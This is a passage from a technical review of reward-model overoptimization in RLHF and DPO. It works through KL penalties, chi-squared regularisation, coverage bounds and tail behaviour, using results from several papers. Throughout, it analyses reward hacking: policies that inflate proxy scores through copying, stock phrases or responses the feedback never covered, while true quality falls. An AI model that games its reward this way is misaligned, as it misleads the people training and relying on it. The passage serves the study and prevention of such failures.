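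Copying also shows how little KL divergence a large change in behaviour needs. Before training, 8.3% of the sentences in the model's news summaries came word for word from the article, and afterwards 97.5% did. If each summary were a single sentence, the smallest divergence that could produce this change would be

0.975 log(0.975/0.083) + 0.025 log(0.025/0.917) = 2.3 nats

The actual policies may have moved much further, but a limit of 10 nats would not have ruled this habit out.

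New labels on the policy's own responses could not correct the problem, because the labels themselves rewarded copying. Scale AI, which supplied the labellers, checked their work by mixing in questions with known answers, all built from the original model's samples. At first nobody could tell these questions from real ones, but they became distinguishable as the policy changed. Online collection also required answers within about half an hour, and the team often discovered drops in label quality only after training had finished. For its next project, the team planned to collect labels in large batches and keep the reward model frozen while the policy trained.

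### Feedback from many models, and a penalty from one

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, carried out that plan with larger GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on human-written TL;DR summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, then used the fine-tuned model as both the starting policy and the KL reference. They justified the KL penalty as an entropy bonus and as a way to stop the policy from producing "outputs that are too different from those that the reward model has seen".

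But the reward model had seen summaries from many sources. Labellers compared pairs drawn from the initial policy, the current policy, the original Reddit authors and various baselines. The team had no systematic plan for choosing these sources and describes the choices as exploratory. The paper's appendix lists every pair of sources with its label count, about 64,700 comparisons in total, and the counts show how far the feedback was from the reference:

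- 44% of the comparisons included a human-written summary
- 58% included a summary from one of the two earliest supervised models, which the team later replaced
- 23% included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning
- 4% included a summary sampled directly from the final 1.3B model's reference, and 1% one from the 6.7B model's reference

These counts may exaggerate the mismatch, because all the supervised models learned from versions of the same Reddit data and probably wrote similar summaries. The counts also bound the mismatch. If the reference wrote a share w of the labelled summaries, π_ref is at most 1/w times μ for every response, so the term the penalty omits is at most log(1/w). The 1.3B reference wrote 3.0% of the individual summaries and the 6.7B reference wrote 0.5%, so the upper bounds are 3.5 and 5.3 nats. These bounds assume that the team sampled the labelled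 summaries the same way as the reference samples in the penalty, and that the shares were similar from post to post.

The policies' KL divergence from their references, which the penalty does measure, was larger. With β at 0.05, the final divergence was 18.0 nats for the 1.3B policy and 14.0 nats for the 6.7B policy. A policy 18 nats from its reference can always produce a summary that the reference would produce once in 66 million samples, and the labellers had compared only about 129,000 summaries. Closeness to the reference therefore cannot explain why training worked here.

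Labellers preferred the 1.3B policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Longer summaries account for about five points of the trained policies' scores. The makeup of the feedback data may explain the policy's success. Two earlier reinforcement learning policies, at 9.4 and 19.0 nats from the same 1.3B reference, had written about 14% of the labelled summaries, so the reward model had been trained on the kind of text that heavy optimization produces. The final 1.3B policy may therefore have been closer to the feedback data than to its own reference.

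Copying did not return in the 6.7B policy, which shared 46% of its word pairs with the source post, slightly less than the supervised model's 49%. Stiennon and colleagues had trained their labellers closely, answered their questions in a chat room and checked how often they agreed with the researchers (77% of the time on one set of comparisons). But they had also changed the model size, the starting policy and the collection method, so the improvement can't be credited to the labelling alone.

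### Preference rose with KL, then fell

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far a policy could safely be optimized by training policies with different values of β against an earlier 1.3B reward model. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. They liked the summaries better after light optimization. Further optimization led to overoptimization, as defined earlier. The labellers' preference for the summaries fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model was anti-correlated with human preference.

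At the far end of the range, a policy 250 nats from its reference wrote long, strange summaries full of stock phrases such as "stubbornly postponees" and rows of question marks, though they still reflected the rough gist of the posts. At the low end, small changes in β changed the divergence a lot. Three policies trained against this reward model with β values of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 had divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats.

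The training data for that earlier reward model explain why moving far from the reference policy was risky. The model was trained on about 47,000 comparisons, none of which included a summary from the newer supervised model used as the reference in those three runs. Only one policy trained with reinforcement learning had contributed summaries, and it was 1.8 nats from its own starting point. The most heavily optimised summaries in the data came from best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With N at 63, this method has a divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, or 3.2 nats. All three policies above went further than that, and by the time preference had clearly collapsed, the policy was producing text unlike anything in the feedback.

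Comparing best-of-N with reinforcement learning also gave a reason to doubt that KL divergence reliably measures the damage done by optimization. At the same average reward, labellers judged the two methods' summaries to be about equally good, but the reinforcement learning policies had a higher KL divergence from the supervised model. The same KL divergence can therefore correspond to different quality under different methods. Later scaling studies measured overoptimization in much more detail.

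### How they tested the reward model

Ziegler and colleagues judged their reward models mainly by the policies trained with them. Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often the reward model agreed with people on several kinds of summary. In each row below, both summaries in a pair came from the same model, so the reward model could not score well just by favouring the better model's summaries.

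| Summaries compared | Reward model (6.7B) agrees with labeller | Two labellers agree | Longer summary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 1.3B supervised model | 70.8% | 68.6% | 54.4% |
| Reddit, 6.7B supervised model | 69.7% | 70.8% | 56.9% |
| Reddit, 6.7B trained policy | 62.3% | 60.4% | 55.8% |
| News, 6.7B supervised model | 66.5% | 66.9% | 62.4% |

The reward model's agreement with labellers fell by seven points between summaries from the supervised 6.7B model and those from the policy trained from it. This looks like the distributional shift that the 2019 paper had warned of, but agreement between labellers also fell, by ten points (with a standard error of about six on the lower figure). The trained policy's summaries may simply have been harder to tell apart, so the drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that the reward model had become worse.

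Although trained only on Reddit summaries, the reward model agreed with labellers on news summaries almost as often as they agreed with each other. But always picking the longer summary would have matched the labellers' choices 62.4% of the time, so length alone could account for most of the reward model's advantage over guessing.

The team also had people make minimal edits that improved a summary, then compared how often other people and the reward model favored the edited version. The 6.7B reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, and people chose it 84.1% of the time (the appendix gives 83.7% and 85.6%). When the edit made the summary shorter, these figures fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. When someone had swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

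One failure probably came from the prompts. The team added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where users tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The 1.3B reward model preferred the version with the pointless question about two thirds of the time, and the 6.7B model did so a quarter of the time. About two thirds of the Reddit dataset came from relationship forums, where such a question often belongs.

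These tests used summaries from supervised models, human-written summaries, altered versions of both, extracts from the posts, and samples from a policy that people liked. None used summaries from a policy that had gone past the peak. A reward model could pass all of these tests and still give high scores to text like the samples at 250 nats.

### Which distributions matched

| Experiment | Source of the reward model's data (μ) | KL reference | Match between μ and π_ref |
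|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, offline | The original model | The original model | Yes, apart from the full-stop and line-break filters |
| Ziegler and colleagues, online | The original model, then successive policies | The original model | At the start only, after which μ followed the policy |
| Ziegler and colleagues, artificial sentiment reward | Amazon reviews | GPT-2 fine-tuned on books | No |
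| Stiennon and colleagues, earlier reward model | People, older supervised models and lightly optimised policies | A newer supervised model | Not exactly, though the supervised models were closely related |
| Stiennon and colleagues, final reward models | The same sources, newer supervised models and more strongly optimised policies | The newest supervised model of each size | Partly |

Only the offline experiments met the condition that makes the claim true at the start of training, and their results were mixed. Feedback on the reference policy's responses was enough for style but apparently not for summaries, where labeling responses from the policy being trained helped. The best summarization results came from feedback on text that did not match the reference policy's output and included responses from policies that training had already changed.

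The fall in preference in the 2020 experiments has two possible causes. The policies moved far from their reference, and the reward model had never trained on samples from the newer supervised model that served as the reference in the three documented runs. To separate these causes, an experiment would have to collect all its feedback on samples from the reference, then move the policy a measured distance away from it.

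## Overoptimization when the feedback comes from the reference itself

Two years later, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI ran a similar experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter network from the InstructGPT project, and treated its score as the true quality of a response, so they could measure true quality throughout training without human labelling. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred in each pair. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They kept the other 10,000 to measure validation loss, so ν equals μ.

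Whether μ also equals π_ref depends on what generated the pairs. Gao and colleagues describe them as "rollouts from the policy" without naming the policy. They almost certainly mean the starting policy, a supervised fine-tuned model, because they needed comparisons to train a proxy before they could optimise any policy against it. Some of the theorems below assume that μ equals π_ref, so the matched case does not depend only on this reading.

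### The gold score rises, then falls

The team optimised policies against each proxy in two ways, by best-of-N sampling and by reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF. With d = √KL(π‖π_ref), and the starting policy's gold score set to zero, these formulas fitted the gold score:

- best-of-N: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between proxies. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the starting policy's score at four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to the starting score at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement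 learning formula can't hold very near the start, where its slope is infinite.

So overoptimization occurs even when the feedback comes from the reference. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to training, which moves the policy away from the responses the proxy learned from. Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a fixed share of every gain in it would be real, and the gold score would keep rising. That share would be 75% if the noise had a third of the variance of quality.

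One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N at 10 (1.4 nats), a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With N at 100 (3.6 nats), it picked a sentence about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. With N at 30,000, it picked a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Single questions are much noisier than the averages behind the curves, but this one shows that the gold model can also score answers wrongly.

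Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced overoptimization, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. There was also weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss were equally robust, whatever their size and amount of data, which is encouraging for validating reward models on the reference's own responses. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

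### The penalty worked like early stopping

None of those reinforcement learning runs used a KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A penalised run settled at a smaller divergence, but at any given divergence its gold score was no better than an unpenalised run's. Its proxy score was higher, so the gap between the two scores was wider. They compare the penalty's effect to early stopping and warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how much each update can change the policy, and they could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

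Later experiments look more favourable to the penalty. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), PPO on an ordinary reward model gave much better policies with the KL penalty than without it. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), training without regularization usually improved only modestly on the starting model. A KL penalty did "decently well", and a penalty on large gradients did better in most cases. These findings are consistent with the 2022 result, because early stopping would also beat a run that continues past the peak. Gao and colleagues made a sharper test by comparing penalised and unpenalised runs at the same divergence.

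Their formula also gives an estimate of how much fresh feedback helps. Suppose a team covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model at the start of each. If a and b stay the same and distances add up across rounds, the final gold score is b d log k higher than with a single round. Gao and colleagues derived this without testing it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

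### Heavy tails make a small KL divergence worthless

Even a small KL divergence from the reference is not always safe, so early stopping may not be enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether it is safe depends on the tail of the reward distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than e^(−st) for every positive s. If the reward model's scores on the reference's responses are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M and any positive budget ε, some policy has an average score above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε.

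The proof constructs such a policy. Let p(t) be the probability that a response from the reference scores above t. For a constant c and a large t, the policy raises this probability to c/t by multiplying the probability of every response that scores above t by the same factor. It scales down the probabilities of the other responses to compensate.

- The policy has moved nearly c/t of its probability to responses that score above t, so the average score rises by roughly c or more.
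- The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/p(t)). In a heavy tail, log(1/p(t)) eventually falls below st for any s, so the divergence falls below cs and tends to zero as t grows.

For example, suppose that the reward model's error on the reference's responses exceeds t with probability 1/t², for t above 1. Errors above 10,000 then have a probability of 1 in 100 million. A policy that raises this to 1% has a divergence of

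0.01 log(0.01/10^(−8)) + 0.99 log 0.99 = 0.13 nats

and its average score rises by at least 100. The actual rise is about 200, because errors above 10,000 average 20,000 in this distribution. Using errors above a million 0.01% of the time gives the same rise for 0.0017 nats. By contrast, if the error had an exponential tail with mean 1, a budget of 0.13 nats could raise the average by only 0.6, and a rise of 100 would cost 95 nats.

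Drawing the feedback from the reference does not prevent overoptimization here. A feedback set of 200,000 responses from the reference has a 0.2% chance of containing even one error above 10,000, and held-out comparisons are no more likely to reveal such an error.

Kwa and colleagues also show that if true quality has a light tail, a policy with a tiny KL divergence has nearly the same average quality as the reference. The policy in the example would therefore receive an enormous reward for almost no improvement. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The same failure can occur without a KL penalty, when a system simply keeps responses that score above a threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the kept responses approaches the overall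 average as the threshold rises.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence would more likely grow together if the penalty coefficient were fixed. They think the failure is more likely when trainers cap the divergence, or adjust the coefficient to keep the divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did.

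### The tails of two real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores were roughly normal, and Starling's were ambiguous. But random tokens don't resemble what a reference policy writes. On 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat, Starling's scores were also close to normal, and therefore light-tailed.

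Sampling shows little about responses rarer than about 1 in 16,000, so they also used an adversarial attack method to search for high-scoring token sequences. The best sequence it found had a modest score, and Llama gave it a probability of about e^(−1,340). A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

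These results make catastrophic Goodhart look unlikely for those two models, but other models may differ, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. A trainer can also remove the problem by bounding the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes rewarding a response with the Bradley–Terry probability that it beats a reference response, which always lies between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues caution that bounding can distort the goal when true values are heavy-tailed, such as a trading agent's profits.

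### Light tails are not enough either

If reward models usually have light tails, it is puzzling that the gold score fell in the 2022 experiments. Kwa and colleagues prove that when error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises quality without limit. In the formula for the optimal policy, the factor exp(score/β) splits into exp(quality/β) × exp(error/β) when the score is quality plus error. If quality and error are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of quality, which is the same as if the reward model made no errors.

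They conclude that error and quality were probably dependent in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so that the responses with the most inflated scores tended to be bad. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Dependence between a reward model's errors and response quality can do harm even when the model is unbiased at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes normally distributed errors only on responses with quality between −1 and 1. Selecting for very high scores then yields mostly mediocre responses with large errors. The paper gives the limiting quality as 0, but the selected responses concentrate at 1, the top of the range where errors occur. Even with the corrected limit, the errors do harm, because selecting on error-free scores would have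 raised quality without limit.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give an example with bounded rewards and feedback drawn entirely from the reference. With 10,000 comparisons, it works out as follows:

| Kind of response | Probability under π_ref | True value | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 0.00005 | 1 | 0 |
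| Rare and bad | 0.00005 | 0 | 1 |
| Poor | 0.4999 | 0 | 0 |

There is a 13.5% chance that none of the 20,000 compared responses is of either rare kind. In that case, the learned scores fit the data exactly as well as the true values do, and training may settle on the wrong scores. Their average absolute error under the reference is only 1 in 10,000. But at β = 0.05, the optimal policy for the learned scores produces the rare bad response 69% of the time. Its average true value is 0.16, compared with the reference's 0.25, and its KL divergence from the reference is 6.4 nats, about what Ziegler and colleagues allowed their descriptiveness models.

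A reward model can therefore have a very low error on matched data and still lead a KL-regularised policy to a worse result than no training. A stronger penalty would have worked in this case, since the probability of the bad response falls to 1.5% at β = 0.1. Huang and colleagues extend the example so that no value of β is satisfactory.

### Why χ² gives a guarantee

Huang and colleagues propose penalising the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, the quantity inside the coverage coefficient. When training raises the probability of a rare kind of response from p to q, the KL divergence grows by about q log(q/p) and the χ² divergence by about q²/p. For the rare bad response, KL grows by about 6.5 nats and χ² by about 9,500.

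This matters because of the change-of-measure bound from the three-response example. If ε is the root-mean-square error on the reference's responses, the average error under π is at most ε√(1 + χ²), which is no more than ε + ε√χ². A penalty of βχ² eventually outgrows this, whatever policy training chooses:

ε√χ² − βχ² ≤ ε²/(4β)

With ε = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.006. With the first ε added, the average overestimate can exceed the penalty by at most 0.056. A KL penalty does not guarantee such a bound, because χ² can be exponentially larger than the KL divergence.

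The two penalties also differ in how much they let a response's probability grow. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy can multiply it by as much as exp(R/β), where R is the range of the reward. Under the combined χ² and KL penalty that Huang and colleagues use, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. In the earlier three-response example, made-up citations rose from 1% to 20% of responses under the KL penalty. A χ² penalty scaled to equal the KL penalty for small changes would have let them rise to 4.2%.

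χ² does have a limit with heavy tails, since the bound is useless if ε is infinite. If the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, its standard deviation is 0.87, and no policy can raise its average by more than 0.87√χ². With the 1/t² tail used above, the variance is infinite and this guarantee disappears, although any finite test sample would still show a finite error. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies a wider family, the Rényi divergences of order above 1, where order 2 corresponds to χ². A limit on any of them prevents unbounded reward inflation when the tail is at most of the form exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. That excludes power laws such as 1/t², but Hölder's inequality gives a separate guarantee for this tail at order 3, because order 3 requires only a finite average of the error raised to the power 1.5.

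Huang and colleagues built their penalty into χPO, a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In theory, the number of comparisons χPO needs depends on how well the reference covers the policy one hopes to match, whereas the number DPO needs depends on the worst-covered policy that training could choose. χPO's guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve it without some such assumption.

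They tested both methods on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and GPT-4o compared the results with a baseline:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The methods are indistinguishable at the standard setting in the first row, but χPO degrades much less with long training and a weak penalty. The theorem assumes that the reference wrote both responses in every pair, whereas these comparisons came from the TL;DR data of Stiennon and colleagues, whose responses were written years earlier by people and OpenAI's models. The experiment is therefore evidence that χPO is robust in practice, but it doesn't test the theorem under its own assumption.

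### Correlation under the reference

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach a similar guarantee without assuming anything about how the reward model learned. They require only that its scores have a positive correlation r with true reward on the reference's responses. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 on those responses. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder, which also has mean 0 and variance 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remainder's average under π is at most √χ²(π‖π_ref). Rearranging gives their main theorem:

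true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²(π‖π_ref))]

with both gains over the reference in standard deviations. If r is 0.8, a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation with a χ² of 1 must raise true reward by at least half a standard deviation. With a χ² of 4 and the same proxy gain, the bound is −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried this on a language model, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The starting policy had a true reward of 16.4, which fell to 9.2 after training without regularization. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median true reward was 16.8 with KL and 16.9 with χ². The difference of 0.13 is half the KL runs' standard deviation across five seeds, so it is weak evidence about which penalty is better. The results show more clearly that both penalties prevented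 a collapse. The χ² penalty also worked over a wider range of coefficients.

Their other environments, such as a simulator of insulin dosing, involve long sequences of actions, where a small change in each action can lead to very different states. Penalising differences in the states and actions the policy visits helped in these environments. For a single chatbot response, the two kinds of penalty are the same, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

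Both guarantees depend on the reference. Huang and colleagues need feedback on its responses (μ = π_ref), while Laidlaw and colleagues need the correlation measured on them (ν = π_ref). In the three-response example, the learned score has a correlation with true value of 0.81 on the feedback distribution but −0.82 on the reference's responses. A team that put 0.81 into Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem would expect a useful reward model, even though the theorem doesn't apply.

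### How much a clean test permits

When μ, ν and π_ref coincide, the term that the KL penalty omits is zero. The remaining risk comes from responses too rare to appear in the feedback or the test. If errors are bounded, a small KL divergence limits that risk, and we can calculate the limit.

Suppose testers examine 10,000 responses from the reference and find none of some harmful kind. They can then say with 95% confidence that the reference writes that kind at most 3 times in 10,000. The largest share it could have under a trained policy depends on the KL divergence:

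| KL(π‖π_ref), in nats | Largest possible share |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 8.1 | 100% |

The guarantee is useful at 0.1 nats, but weak or absent at the 6 to 19 nats that OpenAI's teams reported for many of their trained policies. Good results at those higher KL values must depend on how the reward model generalises.

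## Direct preference optimization on responses written by other models

The guarantees for the matched case require feedback on responses sampled from the reference policy. But teams that use DPO often train on public comparisons of responses written by other models, and use their starting model as the reference. DPO also trains without sampling from the policy, so it never estimates KL(π‖π_ref), the one divergence that ordinary RLHF controls.

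### The loss and its implicit reward

The formula for the optimal policy, solved for the reward, gives r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, substituted this into the Bradley–Terry model. Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels, and the loss for one comparison becomes

−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

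The DPO loss is the ordinary reward-model loss with the score replaced by an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), so minimizing it trains the policy directly. Each step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly.

In RLHF, β multiplies a KL divergence that trainers estimate from the policy's own responses. In DPO, β sets how far the log ratios of two compared responses should differ. For a reward gap of 1, they should differ by 1/β, which is 10 nats at β = 0.1. The two uses of β would lead to the same policy if the comparisons determined the reward of every response, but real comparisons never determine all of those rewards.

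### Public data and the original remedy

Rafailov and colleagues first describe a procedure in which the reference model writes both responses to each prompt and people compare them. They add that practitioners would rather reuse public data. Only one of their three tasks used comparisons of the reference model's responses. In that task, a version of GPT-2 continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier ranked the continuations. DPO achieved higher reward there than PPO at every KL divergence they measured. For summaries, they used the TL;DR comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, which they describe as samples from a different but similarly trained model, although people had written many of the summaries. For dialogue, they used 170,000 conversations from Anthropic, each ending in two responses by an unidentified model.

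UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, is further from any single reference. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) describe it in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* as GPT-4's ratings of responses from four models. If a team starts from a fifth model, its reference wrote none of those responses.

As a remedy, Rafailov and colleagues proposed using the model that wrote the responses as the reference if it is available. If it isn't, they proposed fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses alone and using the result as both the reference and the starting point. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, this way for the Anthropic dialogues. After DPO, GPT-4 rated its responses better than the preferred responses in the data more often than not. Lee and colleagues still prepared their reference this way for the same dialogues in 2025.

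The remedy would work well if the reference matched the distribution of preferred responses exactly. Preferred responses make up half of all the compared responses, so their distribution can't exceed 2μ anywhere. Such a reference would therefore satisfy π_ref ≤ 2μ, and the term the KL penalty omits would be at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, for every policy.

In practice, a fitted reference gives some probability to responses outside the data, and fine-tuning does little to discourage this. Fine-tuning maximises the likelihood of the preferred responses, so it heavily penalises a reference that gives one of them too little probability. But if the fitted reference puts 1% of its probability on responses that never occur in the data, its average log-likelihood falls by only 0.01 nats, while KL(π_ref‖μ) becomes infinite. Fine-tuning the reference also does nothing to stop the policy from moving to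 responses outside the data once DPO begins.

### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose the data contain only comparisons between responses A and B, but the model can also write C. The reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and β is 0.1.

| Policy (A, B, C) | DPO loss when A is preferred | KL(π‖π_ref), in nats |
|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.20, 0) | 0.626 | 0.20 |
| (0.08, 0.02, 0.90) | 0.626 | 3.84 |

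Both policies write A four times as often as B, and the loss depends only on that ratio. If labellers preferred A 53.5% of the time, both policies would minimise the loss. The second policy writes C 90% of the time, although nobody compared C with anything. If the reference had given C zero probability, the second policy's KL divergence would be infinite and its loss would still be 0.626.

A separate reward model also has to extrapolate to score C. But for the second policy to be the KL-regularised optimum, the reward model would have to score C 0.63 above A, a very large error on a scale from 0 to 1. Under DPO, the same gap between the implicit rewards appears as soon as probability moves to C, and no comparison in the data penalises it.

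*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves that every policy PPO can reach by fitting a reward model to the data also minimises the DPO loss, and that some policies minimise the DPO loss but can't be reached by PPO. The paper uses a similar example, in which the reference writes each of two responses half the time and never writes a third, and the only comparison is between the first two. Any policy that never writes the rejected response minimises the DPO loss, including one that writes the third response 90% of the time. PPO can't produce that policy, because its optimum gives zero probability to any response the reference never writes.

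The strict difference between DPO and PPO exists only if the reference gives the third response a probability of exactly zero. If that probability is even slightly above zero, a sufficiently extreme reward model can make nearly the same bad policy optimal for PPO while fitting the single comparison just as well. In practice, the difference therefore depends on how extreme a learned reward can be and on PPO's use of the policy's own samples.

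Xu and colleagues ran a small test of DPO and PPO, with eight prompts and eight possible responses to each, and found errors under both methods on responses that the preference data did not compare. DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's separate reward model also scored some of these responses too high, but PPO's explicit KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

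### Global coverage and coverage within a KL ball

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) turns this difference into conditions on coverage. Global coverage requires the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) to be at most C_glo for every response and every possible policy. One possible policy always produces the response that is least likely under the reference, so C_glo is one over the smallest probability the reference gives to any response. Local coverage is a weaker condition that requires the ratio to be at most C_ε only for policies within a KL divergence ε of the reference.

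The proof that DPO needs global coverage uses an example with three responses, only two of which have nonzero probability under the reference policy. The implicit reward is slightly too low on those two, by the same amount e, and comparisons between them can't reveal this error. Their probabilities under the trained policy then add up to exp(−e/β), and the third response gets the rest. With e = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the third response gets 39% of the probability, and the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is infinite.

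RLHF with online samples, meaning fresh responses from the current policy, needs only local coverage. When the policy starts producing a new kind of response, those responses appear in the samples and raise the estimated KL divergence. If the learned reward stays within a range R, the trained policy's divergence can't exceed R/β, because beyond that the KL penalty would outweigh any possible reward gain over the reference. The policy therefore stays within a KL ball of that radius, and its shortfall from the best policy is at most a constant times C_ε times the root-mean-square reward error on the reference's responses. DPO's bound replaces C_ε with C_glo.

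For language models, the two coefficients differ less than the theorem suggests. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens, so the reference gives at least one of them a probability of about 10^(−470) or less. C_glo is therefore at least about 10^470. A policy within 10 nats of the reference could write that string 0.9% of the time, so C_ε is only about 100 times smaller than C_glo. Song and colleagues point out that a bounded KL divergence can still amplify errors exponentially, and they assume that C_ε is reasonably small.

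Both theorems also assume that μ equals π_ref, as the matched-case guarantees did. If other models wrote the compared responses, online samples would still limit KL(π‖π_ref), but not the part of KL(π‖μ) that the penalty omits, which caused the problem in the earlier example with made-up citations.

### Adding online samples to DPO

Song and colleagues tested the idea by adding an online KL penalty to DPO. Their method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the labelled pairs and estimates the KL divergence from fresh, unlabelled samples of the policy. They compared it with DPO on the TL;DR summaries with two Pythia models, three runs each, and GPT-4 judged the results:

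| Model | Method | Win rate (standard deviation) | KL(π‖π_ref), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% (2.5) | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% (2.4) | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% (0.4) | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% (1.9) | 49.0 |

The fall in KL is much larger than the variation between runs. The gain in win rate is fairly clear for the larger model but uncertain for the smaller one. After one pass over the data, DPO had moved its policies 45 and 69 nats from the reference, compared with 14 and 18 nats for the final PPO policies of Stiennon and colleagues on the same kind of task. HyPO's policy also drifted less than DPO's over five passes, but it still scored below published PPO results. Song and colleagues suggest that this may be because a separate reward model generalises better. As in the χPO experiment, the reference model had not written the response pairs, although the theorem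 assumes that it had.

They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, changing only its last four layers. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares responses with GPT-4-turbo's, the length-corrected win rate rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, a set of harder questions scored from 1 to 10, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09.

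Moving probability to responses outside the data can help. Several teams had observed that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, which raises the probability of other responses. Song and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial responses, only 50 of which were compared in the data. The responses shared 16 numerical features that determined their quality, so comparisons of some gave information about the rest. DPO correctly raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data. In a second experiment with 500 responses and no shared features, the average probability of the uncompared responses also rose, but the data contained no information about which of them were good. Whether the shift helps depends on how well the network generalises from the compared responses.

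### Reducing the mismatch in practice

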